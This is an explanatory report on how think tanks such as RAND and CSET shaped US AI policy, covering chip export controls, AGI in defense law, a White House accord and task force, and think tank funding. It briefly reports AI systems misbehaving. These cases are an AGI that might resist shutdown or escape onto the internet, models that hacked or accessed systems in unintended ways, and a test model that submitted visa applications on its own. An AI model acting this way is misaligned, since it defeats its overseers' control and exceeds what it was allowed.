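President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He brought back part of its approach on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some of the new order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's. Under the new order, the government asks companies to give it up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, but participation is voluntary. Whether a model is covered depends on a classified test of its cyber abilities instead of a computing threshold.

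Even this version met resistance. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported in May that Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks had played key roles in lobbying Trump not to sign an order. According to the consulting firm EY, the administration shelved that draft but had already reached voluntary agreements with several developers for early access to their models.

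The 10^26 threshold remains in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, which uses it to define the models it covers. This doesn't show that RAND directly influenced the law, since by then any legislator could copy the number from Biden's order.

### CSET and the first chip controls

In October 2022, a year before Biden's AI order, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. CSET researchers had been writing about those tools for more than two years. In April 2020, Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn argued that China could not build advanced chip factories without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. They expected that if the three countries refused to sell it, advanced chipmaking would stay in democracies and China would have to keep buying their chips. The democracies could then block sales for particular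 uses, such as weapons and surveillance.

The 2022 controls followed this reasoning on chipmaking equipment but departed from it in two ways. They blocked exports of the most advanced chips to China for all uses, not just harmful ones, and the United States acted before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join. An official could have read the paper and adopted only the part about equipment, or could have written the same controls without ever seeing it.

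The personnel record is more persuasive. Khan and Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET senior fellow, joined the staff of the National Security Council, where Chhabra became senior director for technology. Ben Buchanan came on loan from CSET, and Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner. Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), but he left a few months before the rule came out. At least some of these people were in a position to use what CSET had learned about the chip industry.

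But they might have favored the controls anyway, and the White House may have hired them because it already favored the controls. Semafor's description is a journalist's judgment, which is weaker evidence than a statement from someone who took part. None of this shows that officials used a particular CSET paper.

American officials had also wanted such controls before CSET wrote about them. In 2018, the year before CSET opened, the Trump administration began pressing the Netherlands to block the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machine to China. In 2020 it cut off the Chinese technology company Huawei from chips made with American tools and restricted exports to China's largest chipmaker.

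Congress also got the same idea from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment so that the United States would stay at least two generations ahead in chips. Matheny was one of its commissioners, so CSET's thinking may have reached officials through the commission as well. But the administration went beyond the commission's advice. In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country should get as far ahead as it could.

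Most likely, officials already wanted to slow China's chip industry and people from CSET helped them work out how. That would still be substantial influence, because export controls depend heavily on technical details. A rule that covers the wrong machine can cost American companies sales without slowing Chinese chipmakers.

### The diffusion rule and its replacements

The controls then spread beyond China. In November 2023 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. In January 2025, a few days before Biden left office, it issued the "AI diffusion rule", which extended licensing to much of the world, with exceptions for countries and data centers it considered safe. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models, according to a summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security,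 the Commerce office that runs export controls.

RAND had published its security levels for model weights the year before, so here too think tanks could claim to have had a matching idea early. But a government that wants to keep China from training advanced models has an obvious reason to stop it from copying them, even without RAND's advice.

The diffusion rule never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. But the press release didn't formally repeal the rule. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO that November whether the announcement itself counted as a rule.

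Older chip export controls remained after the Trump administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", so the break with Biden was less clean than the Examiner's wording suggests. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies abroad was still fully in force.

Trump loosened one of the older restrictions in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for certain chips going to China and began judging each application separately. The policy limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

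A new rule tightened policy again on November 16, 2026. It requires a license for chips going to any data center that would give companies based in China and certain other countries remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy, unlike Biden's order, which was meant to find the largest AI projects in the United States.

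The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary considers these countries unusually likely to be transit points for diverted chips, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule and took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

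The immediate pressure for this rule came from a scandal rather than from research. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how both parties demanded tougher controls after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company accused of helping China get restricted chips. Officials had probably begun work on the 132-page rule before the scandal broke in late October, so the scandal may explain the rule's timing better than its contents. Congress is a plausible source of the contents, since the House had already passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

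### Tracking chips after they are sold

Think tanks have a better claim to early work on chip tracking, though no law yet requires such tracking. In his March 2023 testimony, Matheny suggested that the government consider tracking where advanced AI hardware goes and what people use it for. The next month, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he was worried partly because the models behind new cyber or biological weapons would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology, including its chips. CNAS published its study of controls built into chips in January 2024.

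RAND researchers published a working paper on such controls that same month. Its subtitle refers to exempting chips from Commerce's existing export rules, so in that case the rules came first and the researchers responded to them.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. CNAS published its estimate of chip smuggling the following month, so the estimate can't have inspired the bill, although it gave supporters a useful number.

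The bill's text also matches the research only loosely. In a forum post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a self-described nonexpert, quotes a March 2026 version that would accept periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". So Commerce could satisfy the law without requiring chips to report their location. Rehman objects that predictable audits would give smugglers time to hide the evidence.

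Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two other bills into the annual defense bill. One, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. The other, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, similar to the joint action Khan and Flynn wanted in 2020. None of the three was law yet. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had supplied provisions for the OVERWATCH Act, but the administration had not endorsed the bills.

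Companies have lobbied on both sides. Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the export controls. Nvidia fought a related proposal that year, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. With White House support, Nvidia got the measure removed from the defense bill.

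The research supporting controls was much the same in both years. The more obvious changes in 2026 were the scandal at Nvidia and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Research may have given Congress workable proposals, but it doesn't explain why leaders accepted them when they did.

### Whether the advice was sound

Some critics think the controls have helped the Chinese companies they were meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the controls to the satellite restrictions he voted for in 1998, which led foreign manufacturers to build and advertise satellites without American parts. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He also notes that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, calls the proposed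 tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Huawei's growth is evidence that China is replacing American chips, but China was subsidizing its chip industry before 2022 and would probably have bought more from Huawei even without the export controls. Shipment counts also don't measure the chips' quality or how many more Huawei could have made with better equipment.

The objection applies to some of the think tanks' advice more than to the rest. A ban on American chips gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, while a ban on chipmaking equipment makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Khan and Flynn recommended the equipment ban and would have let China keep buying most chips. If the former congressman is right, the government erred by going further than they advised. The chip tracking Matheny suggested is harder to judge because nobody has yet tried it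 on a large scale.

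## Did think tanks bring AGI into defense law and White House policy?

AGI entered American defense law on December 18, 2025. Section 1535 of that year's defense act requires the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials and prepare for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". RAND can plausibly claim some credit, because RAND's Jim Mitre had testified about AGI to the senator who then proposed such a committee. But the testimony and the law have little in common beyond their subject, and there is even less evidence that think tanks influenced the White House's AI measures of autumn 2026.

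### From a hearing to a law

Mitre testified on March 25, 2025 to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee chaired by Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. On July 31 Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. House and Senate negotiators later put a revised version into the defense act as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

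| Subject | Mitre's testimony | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New body | None proposed | AGI Steering Committee | AI Futures Steering Committee |
| Meaning of AGI | Human-level or better across "a wide variety of cognitive tasks" | Potential to match or exceed people on "most cognitive tasks" | No definition |
| Routes to AGI | Not discussed | Six fields to study, including frontier models, brain-like chips and cognitive science | The same six |
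| Rival countries | Could start a war by misjudging each other's progress | Their progress toward AGI; ways to counter its use | Their use of AI in general, including any pursuit of AGI; ways to counter it |
| Military use | Could upset the balance between armed forces | A strategy for adopting AGI, with loans and purchase commitments as options | A "risk-informed" strategy, without those options |
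| Human control | AGI might resist being turned off | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Guardrails, plus people's ability to override AI |
| Amateurs building weapons | AGI as a "malicious mentor" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Report to Congress | Not proposed | By January 31, 2027 | Same date, with meetings at least quarterly |

The law is clearly based on the bill. Both have the same two co-chairs, nearly all the same members, the same deadlines and an end date of December 31, 2027, and they list the same six technical fields in the same order. On the scale used above for Biden's executive order, draft wording that reappears in the final text is the strongest kind of evidence, but this draft was a senator's, so the match doesn't show that a think tank influenced the law.

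The link between the testimony and the bill is much weaker. Mitre suggested using his five problems as a rubric for judging how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI, but he didn't propose a committee. The bill covers one of those problems, the slow shift in military power, fairly well and touches on rivals' progress. It doesn't mention a sudden wonder weapon, an AI that escapes control or a war that begins with a misjudgment. The bill's list of technical fields isn't in the testimony either. It is closer to CSET's warning that China might reach AGI by some route other than language models, although that resemblance is weak evidence too.

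RAND's advice reached Rounds four months before he acted, which is better evidence of influence than most think tanks have for a report. But Rounds had already been one of the three senators who led AI legislation for Chuck Schumer in 2023, and his office had a Horizon fellow. He may have held the hearing because he was already thinking about AGI. To make a stronger case, RAND would need Rounds or his staff to say that the hearing gave them the idea.

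### What changed on the way

Congress took AGI out of the committee's name and replaced it with "advanced" AI in most of the duties. This makes the committee useful even if AGI never arrives, but it also makes it easier for the committee to avoid its job by writing much of its report about chatbots the Pentagon already uses. A new duty makes that harder by requiring the committee to make policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones.

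The law still mentions AGI several times but no longer defines it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* relied on IBM's definition, which requires AI to match people at any task. Rounds's bill had required AI to match people only at most cognitive tasks. If the committee tells Congress that a rival is far from AGI, Congress will need to ask which definition the committee used.

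The new language on human control is closer to Mitre's concerns than the bill was. But it is about commanders who need to override the military's own AI, and an override switch wouldn't do much about an AI that had escaped onto the internet, which is what Mitre described.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes the most explicit claim of influence. Its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* says ARI "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of the committee provision. It adds that the final text drew on Senate section 1626 and House section 235, so Rounds's bill wasn't the only source.

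ARI says that it advocated for one provision and helped another survive the final negotiations, and it claims no part in two more. This restraint makes its claim about the committee more believable. But advocacy groups need victories to show their supporters, and ARI doesn't give the wording it proposed. In its summary, ARI also describes the defense secretary as leading the committee, but the law gives that job to two other people. If ARI is right, advocates influenced the wording more than RAND did, and RAND's contribution was to help make AGI a respectable subject for a defense committee.

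### Has the committee met?

On paper this is a powerful group, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The law also names the second-ranking officer of each armed service, the vice chief of the National Guard Bureau, four undersecretaries and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department and from defense "innovation centers", but no think tank has a guaranteed seat.

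The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign as of June 30 that it had done so or that the committee had met. This may not mean much, since the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's plans.

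Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee could become a formality. It has no staff or budget of its own, it may meet only three or four times before its report is due, and its members are so busy that they may send subordinates. Officials who wanted to recommend caution would also have to contradict their own secretary. In a January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI do what people intend).

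A committee without staff might ask an FFRDC for help. RAND's National Defense Research Institute is an obvious candidate because it already works for the Office of the Secretary of War and the Joint Staff, where the committee's two co-chairs serve. RAND would then study AGI for a government client, whereas its AGI center chooses its own questions.

The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report due on January 31, 2027. The report will be a better test of RAND's influence than the law is. If the Pentagon organizes the report's threats around RAND's five problems or requests the capabilities that players wanted in the crisis games, that will be good evidence that officials used RAND's work.

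### The call for a Manhattan Project

Congress had already received a more dramatic proposal in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in the annual report of the commission, whose members are appointed by congressional leaders. The commission wanted Congress to fund the program and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry its highest priority rating for supplies.

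Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted a government AGI project in a widely read essay that June, though the timing alone can't show that the commissioners got the idea from him. The idea's best-known defender on the commission was Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defense software company. Helberg said China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's long report offered little evidence for that. CNAS's later study gives Lovely's objection some support. It found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but wasn't guiding the country's AI community.

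Think tanks and researchers disagreed about the proposal. Within weeks, Katzke and Futerman argued against racing, and in January 2025 SCSP called for several such projects. Two months later, SCSP's founder, Eric Schmidt, joined Hendrycks and Wang in warning that a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke rivals into sabotage or worse. RAND's researchers mostly looked for ways to keep the competition stable.

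Section 1535 falls far short of what the commission asked for. Rounds's bill would have had the Pentagon consider loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments to help it adopt AGI, but Congress removed that provision. In November 2025 Trump compared a new program, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, but that program uses AI to speed up research at the Energy Department's laboratories and doesn't set out to build AGI. The phrase "Manhattan Project" in an official document is therefore not enough on its own to show the commission's influence.

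The commission had official standing and a memorable slogan, but the committee proposal passed instead. Forming a committee costs almost nothing, and senators can support one without agreeing on whether AGI is close or whether racing toward it is wise.

### A new name and a voluntary accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing. Researchers normally use "super intelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), gives it the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarizes it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set.

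The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, or until late November, to propose a new legal definition. Until Congress adopts one, a federal document that discusses the risks of super intelligence may be about AGI or ordinary software. The order does not change existing statutes, so the Pentagon's steering committee keeps its name, but its report may have to use the new term.

No think tank seems to have been involved in Trump's order that agencies replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, he had begun promoting the change a week earlier at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the new name as an attempt to improve AI's public image, and cites a poll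 in which 71 percent of people wanted stricter safeguards.

The same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments, which apply to each company:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
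2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too.
4. Make an independent committee of the board responsible for seeing that problems get fixed.

This resembles how large American companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal and outside auditors, and an audit committee on the board, so corporate lawyers could have written it without reading about AGI. In 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott proposed outside reviews that could have held back an unsafe model, but the accord gives its auditors no such power. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

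The companies' promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" has a clearer origin. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording to incidents that the companies had disclosed, and a promise that specific looks like a response to something that had gone wrong. RAND had rehearsed AI agents attacking computer systems on their own in its Robot Insurgency game the year before, but the companies didn't need the game to learn of the problem because they had just seen their own models misbehave.

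### Who advises the task force?

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The group's members include the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of his three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, who also sits on the steering committee under Section 1535.

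The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. That started a 120-day clock, which runs out in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the steering committee's deadline. The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on three areas:

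- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

RAND and the AI companies have worked on all three for years, and Biden's 2023 order covered many of the same topics, so the overlap is weak evidence of where the task force got its list. The third item is more interesting because the administration had been skeptical of talk about dangerous AI, yet now wanted its advisers to study the control of models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a member of the task force, had just dismissed AI leaders' warnings about existential risk as alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

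Defense think tanks don't appear on the published lists of people the task force will consult. Trump named consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A think tank might count as a public interest group, but it would then compete with many others for attention.

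The charter names two outside participants, Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Rice, a former secretary of state, became director of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, in 2020. She is the closest to a think tank representative, although her years in government are reason enough to invite her. Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, co-chairs the science council, so he will help produce the risk report and help the task force consider it.

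At least one foreign-policy think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), published advice anyway. CFR's Vinh Nguyen set out priorities for the task force between its announcement and its first meeting. They ranged from self-regulation to the security of open-weight models and talks with China (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety standards for its members, but he need not have taken the idea from CFR, because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers.

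### Research against events

The AI companies' influence is easier to see. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of Trump's June 2 order asked for 90 days of early access to new models, about three times as long as in the final version. The order also states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of AI models, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. That is the opposite of what RAND researcher Alstott had wanted when he circulated a licensing plan to congressional staff in 2023.

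Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, called parts of the June order "a rehash" of Biden's. If he is right, some of RAND's 2023 advice may have reached Trump's order through Biden's. But Trump left out the parts that most resembled RAND's proposals, the computing threshold and the mandatory reports.

Events then pushed the administration back toward reporting. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Michael is to build a system for reporting hacks and other failures. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such reports.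 The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

In October 2026 Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), these companies would have to report who can access their model weights. They would also have 72 hours to report any theft of the weights, and seven days to report worrying behavior by a model after finding it to be significant. RAND had been writing about stolen weights since 2023, and a staffer could have found a list of security measures in its work, but Banks explained the bill by pointing to foreign adversaries and insider threats.

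The companies' part in these measures is visible partly because executives signed the accord in public and praised it afterward. Advice from analysts is easier to miss. RAND's work on Biden's order became public only when Politico reported it about six weeks after Biden signed it, so a think tank may also have helped draft the accord or the task force's charter without this being publicly known yet.

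## Who pays for research on AGI and national security?

The federal government provides most of RAND's funding, but private gifts and RAND's own operating income fund its AGI center. CSET started with money from a single grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has also given RAND at least $46 million. CNAS and CSIS have a broader mix of donors, including companies that sell weapons. An institution's total budget doesn't show who paid for a particular paper on AGI.

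### RAND's income in fiscal 2025

RAND's *How We're Funded* accounts for $469.7 million in revenue in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 through September 2025.

| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | 82.1 | 17% |
| Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies | 72.6 | 15% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12% |
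| Air Force | 55.7 | 12% |
| Army | 47.1 | 10% |
| Other federal agencies | 18.4 | 4% |
| Contributions | 59.2 | 13% |
| Foundations | 32.2 | 7% |
| State and local governments | 13.8 | 3% |
| Foreign government agencies and international organizations | 11.8 | 3% |
| Other nonprofits | 8.3 | 2% |
| Universities | 3.8 | 1% |
| Companies | 2.9 | 1% |
| Other | 3.5 | 1% |

The six federal rows add up to $334.2 million, or 71 percent of the total. The Air Force, the Army and the first row together make up 39 percent. The health department paid RAND more than the Air Force did, so RAND is less of a military organization than its reputation suggests. Contributions and foundation grants total $91.4 million, or 19 percent.

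RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, the audited accounts for the same year, give a higher federal share of 92 percent. The two percentages are compatible because the 92 percent is the federal share of RAND's US contracts and grants only, which excludes gifts, investment returns and foreign clients. Quoting it as the government's share of RAND's whole budget overstates the government's role.

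Some of the federal money may have paid for work on AI. RAND's clients in fiscal 2025 included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, its advanced research agency DARPA, and the Office of Net Assessment, which Hegseth closed about halfway through that fiscal year. RAND doesn't list the work each one paid for.

AI companies barely appear on RAND's client list. RAND names every client whose active projects came to at least $100,000, and the only large AI developer among them is Microsoft, through its Dutch business. Companies of all kinds supplied just $2.9 million, so Microsoft can't have been a major source of RAND's income. The biggest American weapons makers, such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, aren't on the list. RAND has a good reason to avoid their money, because its FFRDCs are subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

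Gifts have changed more than any other part of the budget. The audited accounts show that contributions rose from $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025, while revenue from contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million. Donors restricted nearly three-quarters of the 2025 contributions to a particular purpose or period.

The audited total for contributions is well above the $59.2 million in the table. RAND seems to categorize its income differently in the two documents, and accounting rules may explain some of the gap. RAND has to count an unconditional pledge in the year a donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years. One large pledge can therefore raise a single year's total sharply, and contributions could fall sharply in fiscal 2026 even if no donor loses interest.

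### Where the AGI center's money comes from

The federal share of RAND's revenue is a poor guide to who funds its AGI research. RAND doesn't say how much of the AGI center's money comes from gifts and how much from "income from operations". The $469.7 million also excludes research that RAND initiates itself, which includes the center's work.

"Income from operations" probably includes whatever RAND has left from client work after paying its costs. Most of RAND's clients are federal agencies, so some of the AGI center's budget may have begun as payments on federal contracts, though the agencies wouldn't control how RAND used the surplus. RAND can also draw on investments that its board has set aside, which supplied $10.7 million in fiscal 2025.

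RAND may have had little surplus to spend that year. Its expenses rose from $464.5 million to $544.4 million, and its unrestricted income fell $13.3 million short of covering them, even counting restricted gifts that RAND had become free to use. The shortfall is for RAND as a whole and is not firm evidence about the AGI center, but it suggests that gifts matter more than they used to for the research RAND chooses itself.

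RAND names 19 philanthropic supporters of Global and Emerging Risks, the division that houses the center:

- **Grantmakers and foundations:** Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Valhalla Foundation, the Sea Grape Foundation, the Waking Up Foundation, the Li Lu Humanitarian Foundation and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse
- **Organizations that pool or direct other people's donations:** the Audacious Project, Longview, Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden
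- **Individuals:** Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Michael Tang; and Chris Anderson, the former head of TED, with Jacqueline Novogratz
- **Others:** DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Fathom and the division's own advisory board

The division also works on biological threats, climate and competition between great powers, so a donor on this list, such as Pew, may not have paid for any research on AGI.

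No AI developer is on the list, but two of the people behind these donations have invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first major funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds both Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, took part in it.

Coefficient Giving is also easy to overlook on RAND's organization-wide list of funders, because it appears under unrestricted gifts rather than among the grantmakers. The entry is "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)". The trust is a charity that holds money for donors and pays it out on their advice. RAND lists the trust again among donors who directed their gifts to a purpose, but doesn't say who recommended that money. The list also includes Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and DAFgiving360, which offer similar accounts, so some of RAND's larger donors are effectively anonymous to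 the public.

### Coefficient Giving's gifts to RAND

RAND doesn't publish how much each donor gave, but this donor publishes the amounts of its own gifts. Its older records still carry the Open Philanthropy name, including Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*, which covers a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also has pages for many of the same gifts, including one titled *RAND Corporation* for a gift in April 2024.

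| Date | Millions of dollars | Use | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 5.5 | Technology policy training; a research fund on emerging technology and security | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | 10.5 | The same two, plus RAND's graduate school and a new China research center | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | 2.5 | Technology policy training; the research fund | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
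| 2024, probably July | 5.0 | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | 6.0 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | 2.5 | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| Undated | 14.0 | Biosecurity research and training | Good Ventures |

The gifts total $46 million, of which $32 million falls under the funder's work on risks from advanced AI. Two of the gifts appear on both websites, and counting them twice would overstate the total by $8.5 million.

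Open Philanthropy let Jason Matheny, RAND's president, decide which programs would get the money from all seven gifts. Foundations normally fund a project described in a proposal, but here the funder relied largely on its confidence in Matheny. It said it had been impressed by his earlier work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended at least four of the gifts. He had also investigated the grant that launched CSET under Matheny in 2019.

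Matheny's discretion as RAND's president makes it harder to describe the gifts as either free of conditions or tied to a cause. RAND lists money from Coefficient Giving under unrestricted gifts, which fits the terms. But the funder lists the AI gifts under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and its grant pages already include the uses Matheny chose. Given his interests, it could reasonably expect him to spend the money on subjects it cared about, even though it hadn't told him to.

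None of the seven gifts names the AGI center. The closest match is the research fund on emerging technology, which was meant to produce information for policymakers. It would be a natural source of funding for papers on AGI, but that is a guess. The August 2024 gift is easier to trace. It was for the Technology and Security Policy Center, which later became part of RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology.

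Four of Coefficient Giving's gifts, worth $24 million in total, fall within RAND's fiscal 2024. They equal less than 5 percent of the $510.7 million RAND took in that year from all sources, but nearly three-quarters of the $32.7 million it recorded as contributions. The second comparison is approximate because RAND may have booked some of the money as grants or in a different year, but Coefficient Giving clearly provided a large part of RAND's private support. Officials who know that RAND is mostly federally funded could still underestimate how much Coefficient Giving supported the research RAND chose for itself.

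But only $2.5 million of the dated gifts falls in the next year, fiscal 2025, when contributions to RAND nearly tripled. Most of the increase must have come from other donors or from gifts that aren't in the table.

One likely source of the increase in contributions to RAND is the Audacious Project, which funds Canary, RAND's testing effort with METR. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the program raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR. The remaining $21 million or so was presumably for RAND. METR announced the funding in October 2024, the first month of RAND's fiscal 2025. If RAND recorded its whole share that year, Canary would account for about a third of the increase.

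Tallinn has given less. *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's database of grants compiled from other sources, lists about $1 million from him in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. RAND's donor list partly confirms this by naming Tallinn among those who gave at least $100,000 for a particular purpose.

### How one funder launched CSET

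Coefficient Giving has given CSET more than twice as much as the gifts to RAND in the table above, although CSET is far smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* records the founding grant of $55 million over five years. Coefficient Giving made two more grants in 2021, the first for $8 million, according to Good Ventures, and the second for $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

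| Date | Grant, in millions of dollars | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 55.00 | 55.00 |
| January 2021 | 8.00 | 63.00 |
| August 2021 | 38.92 | 101.92 |

These records show why sources disagree about how much CSET received. The $55 million figure covers only the founding grant and has been out of date since the first additional grant. In 2021, CSET announced that an "enhanced grant agreement" with its main funder had raised the total to more than $100 million, which matches the sum of all three grants.

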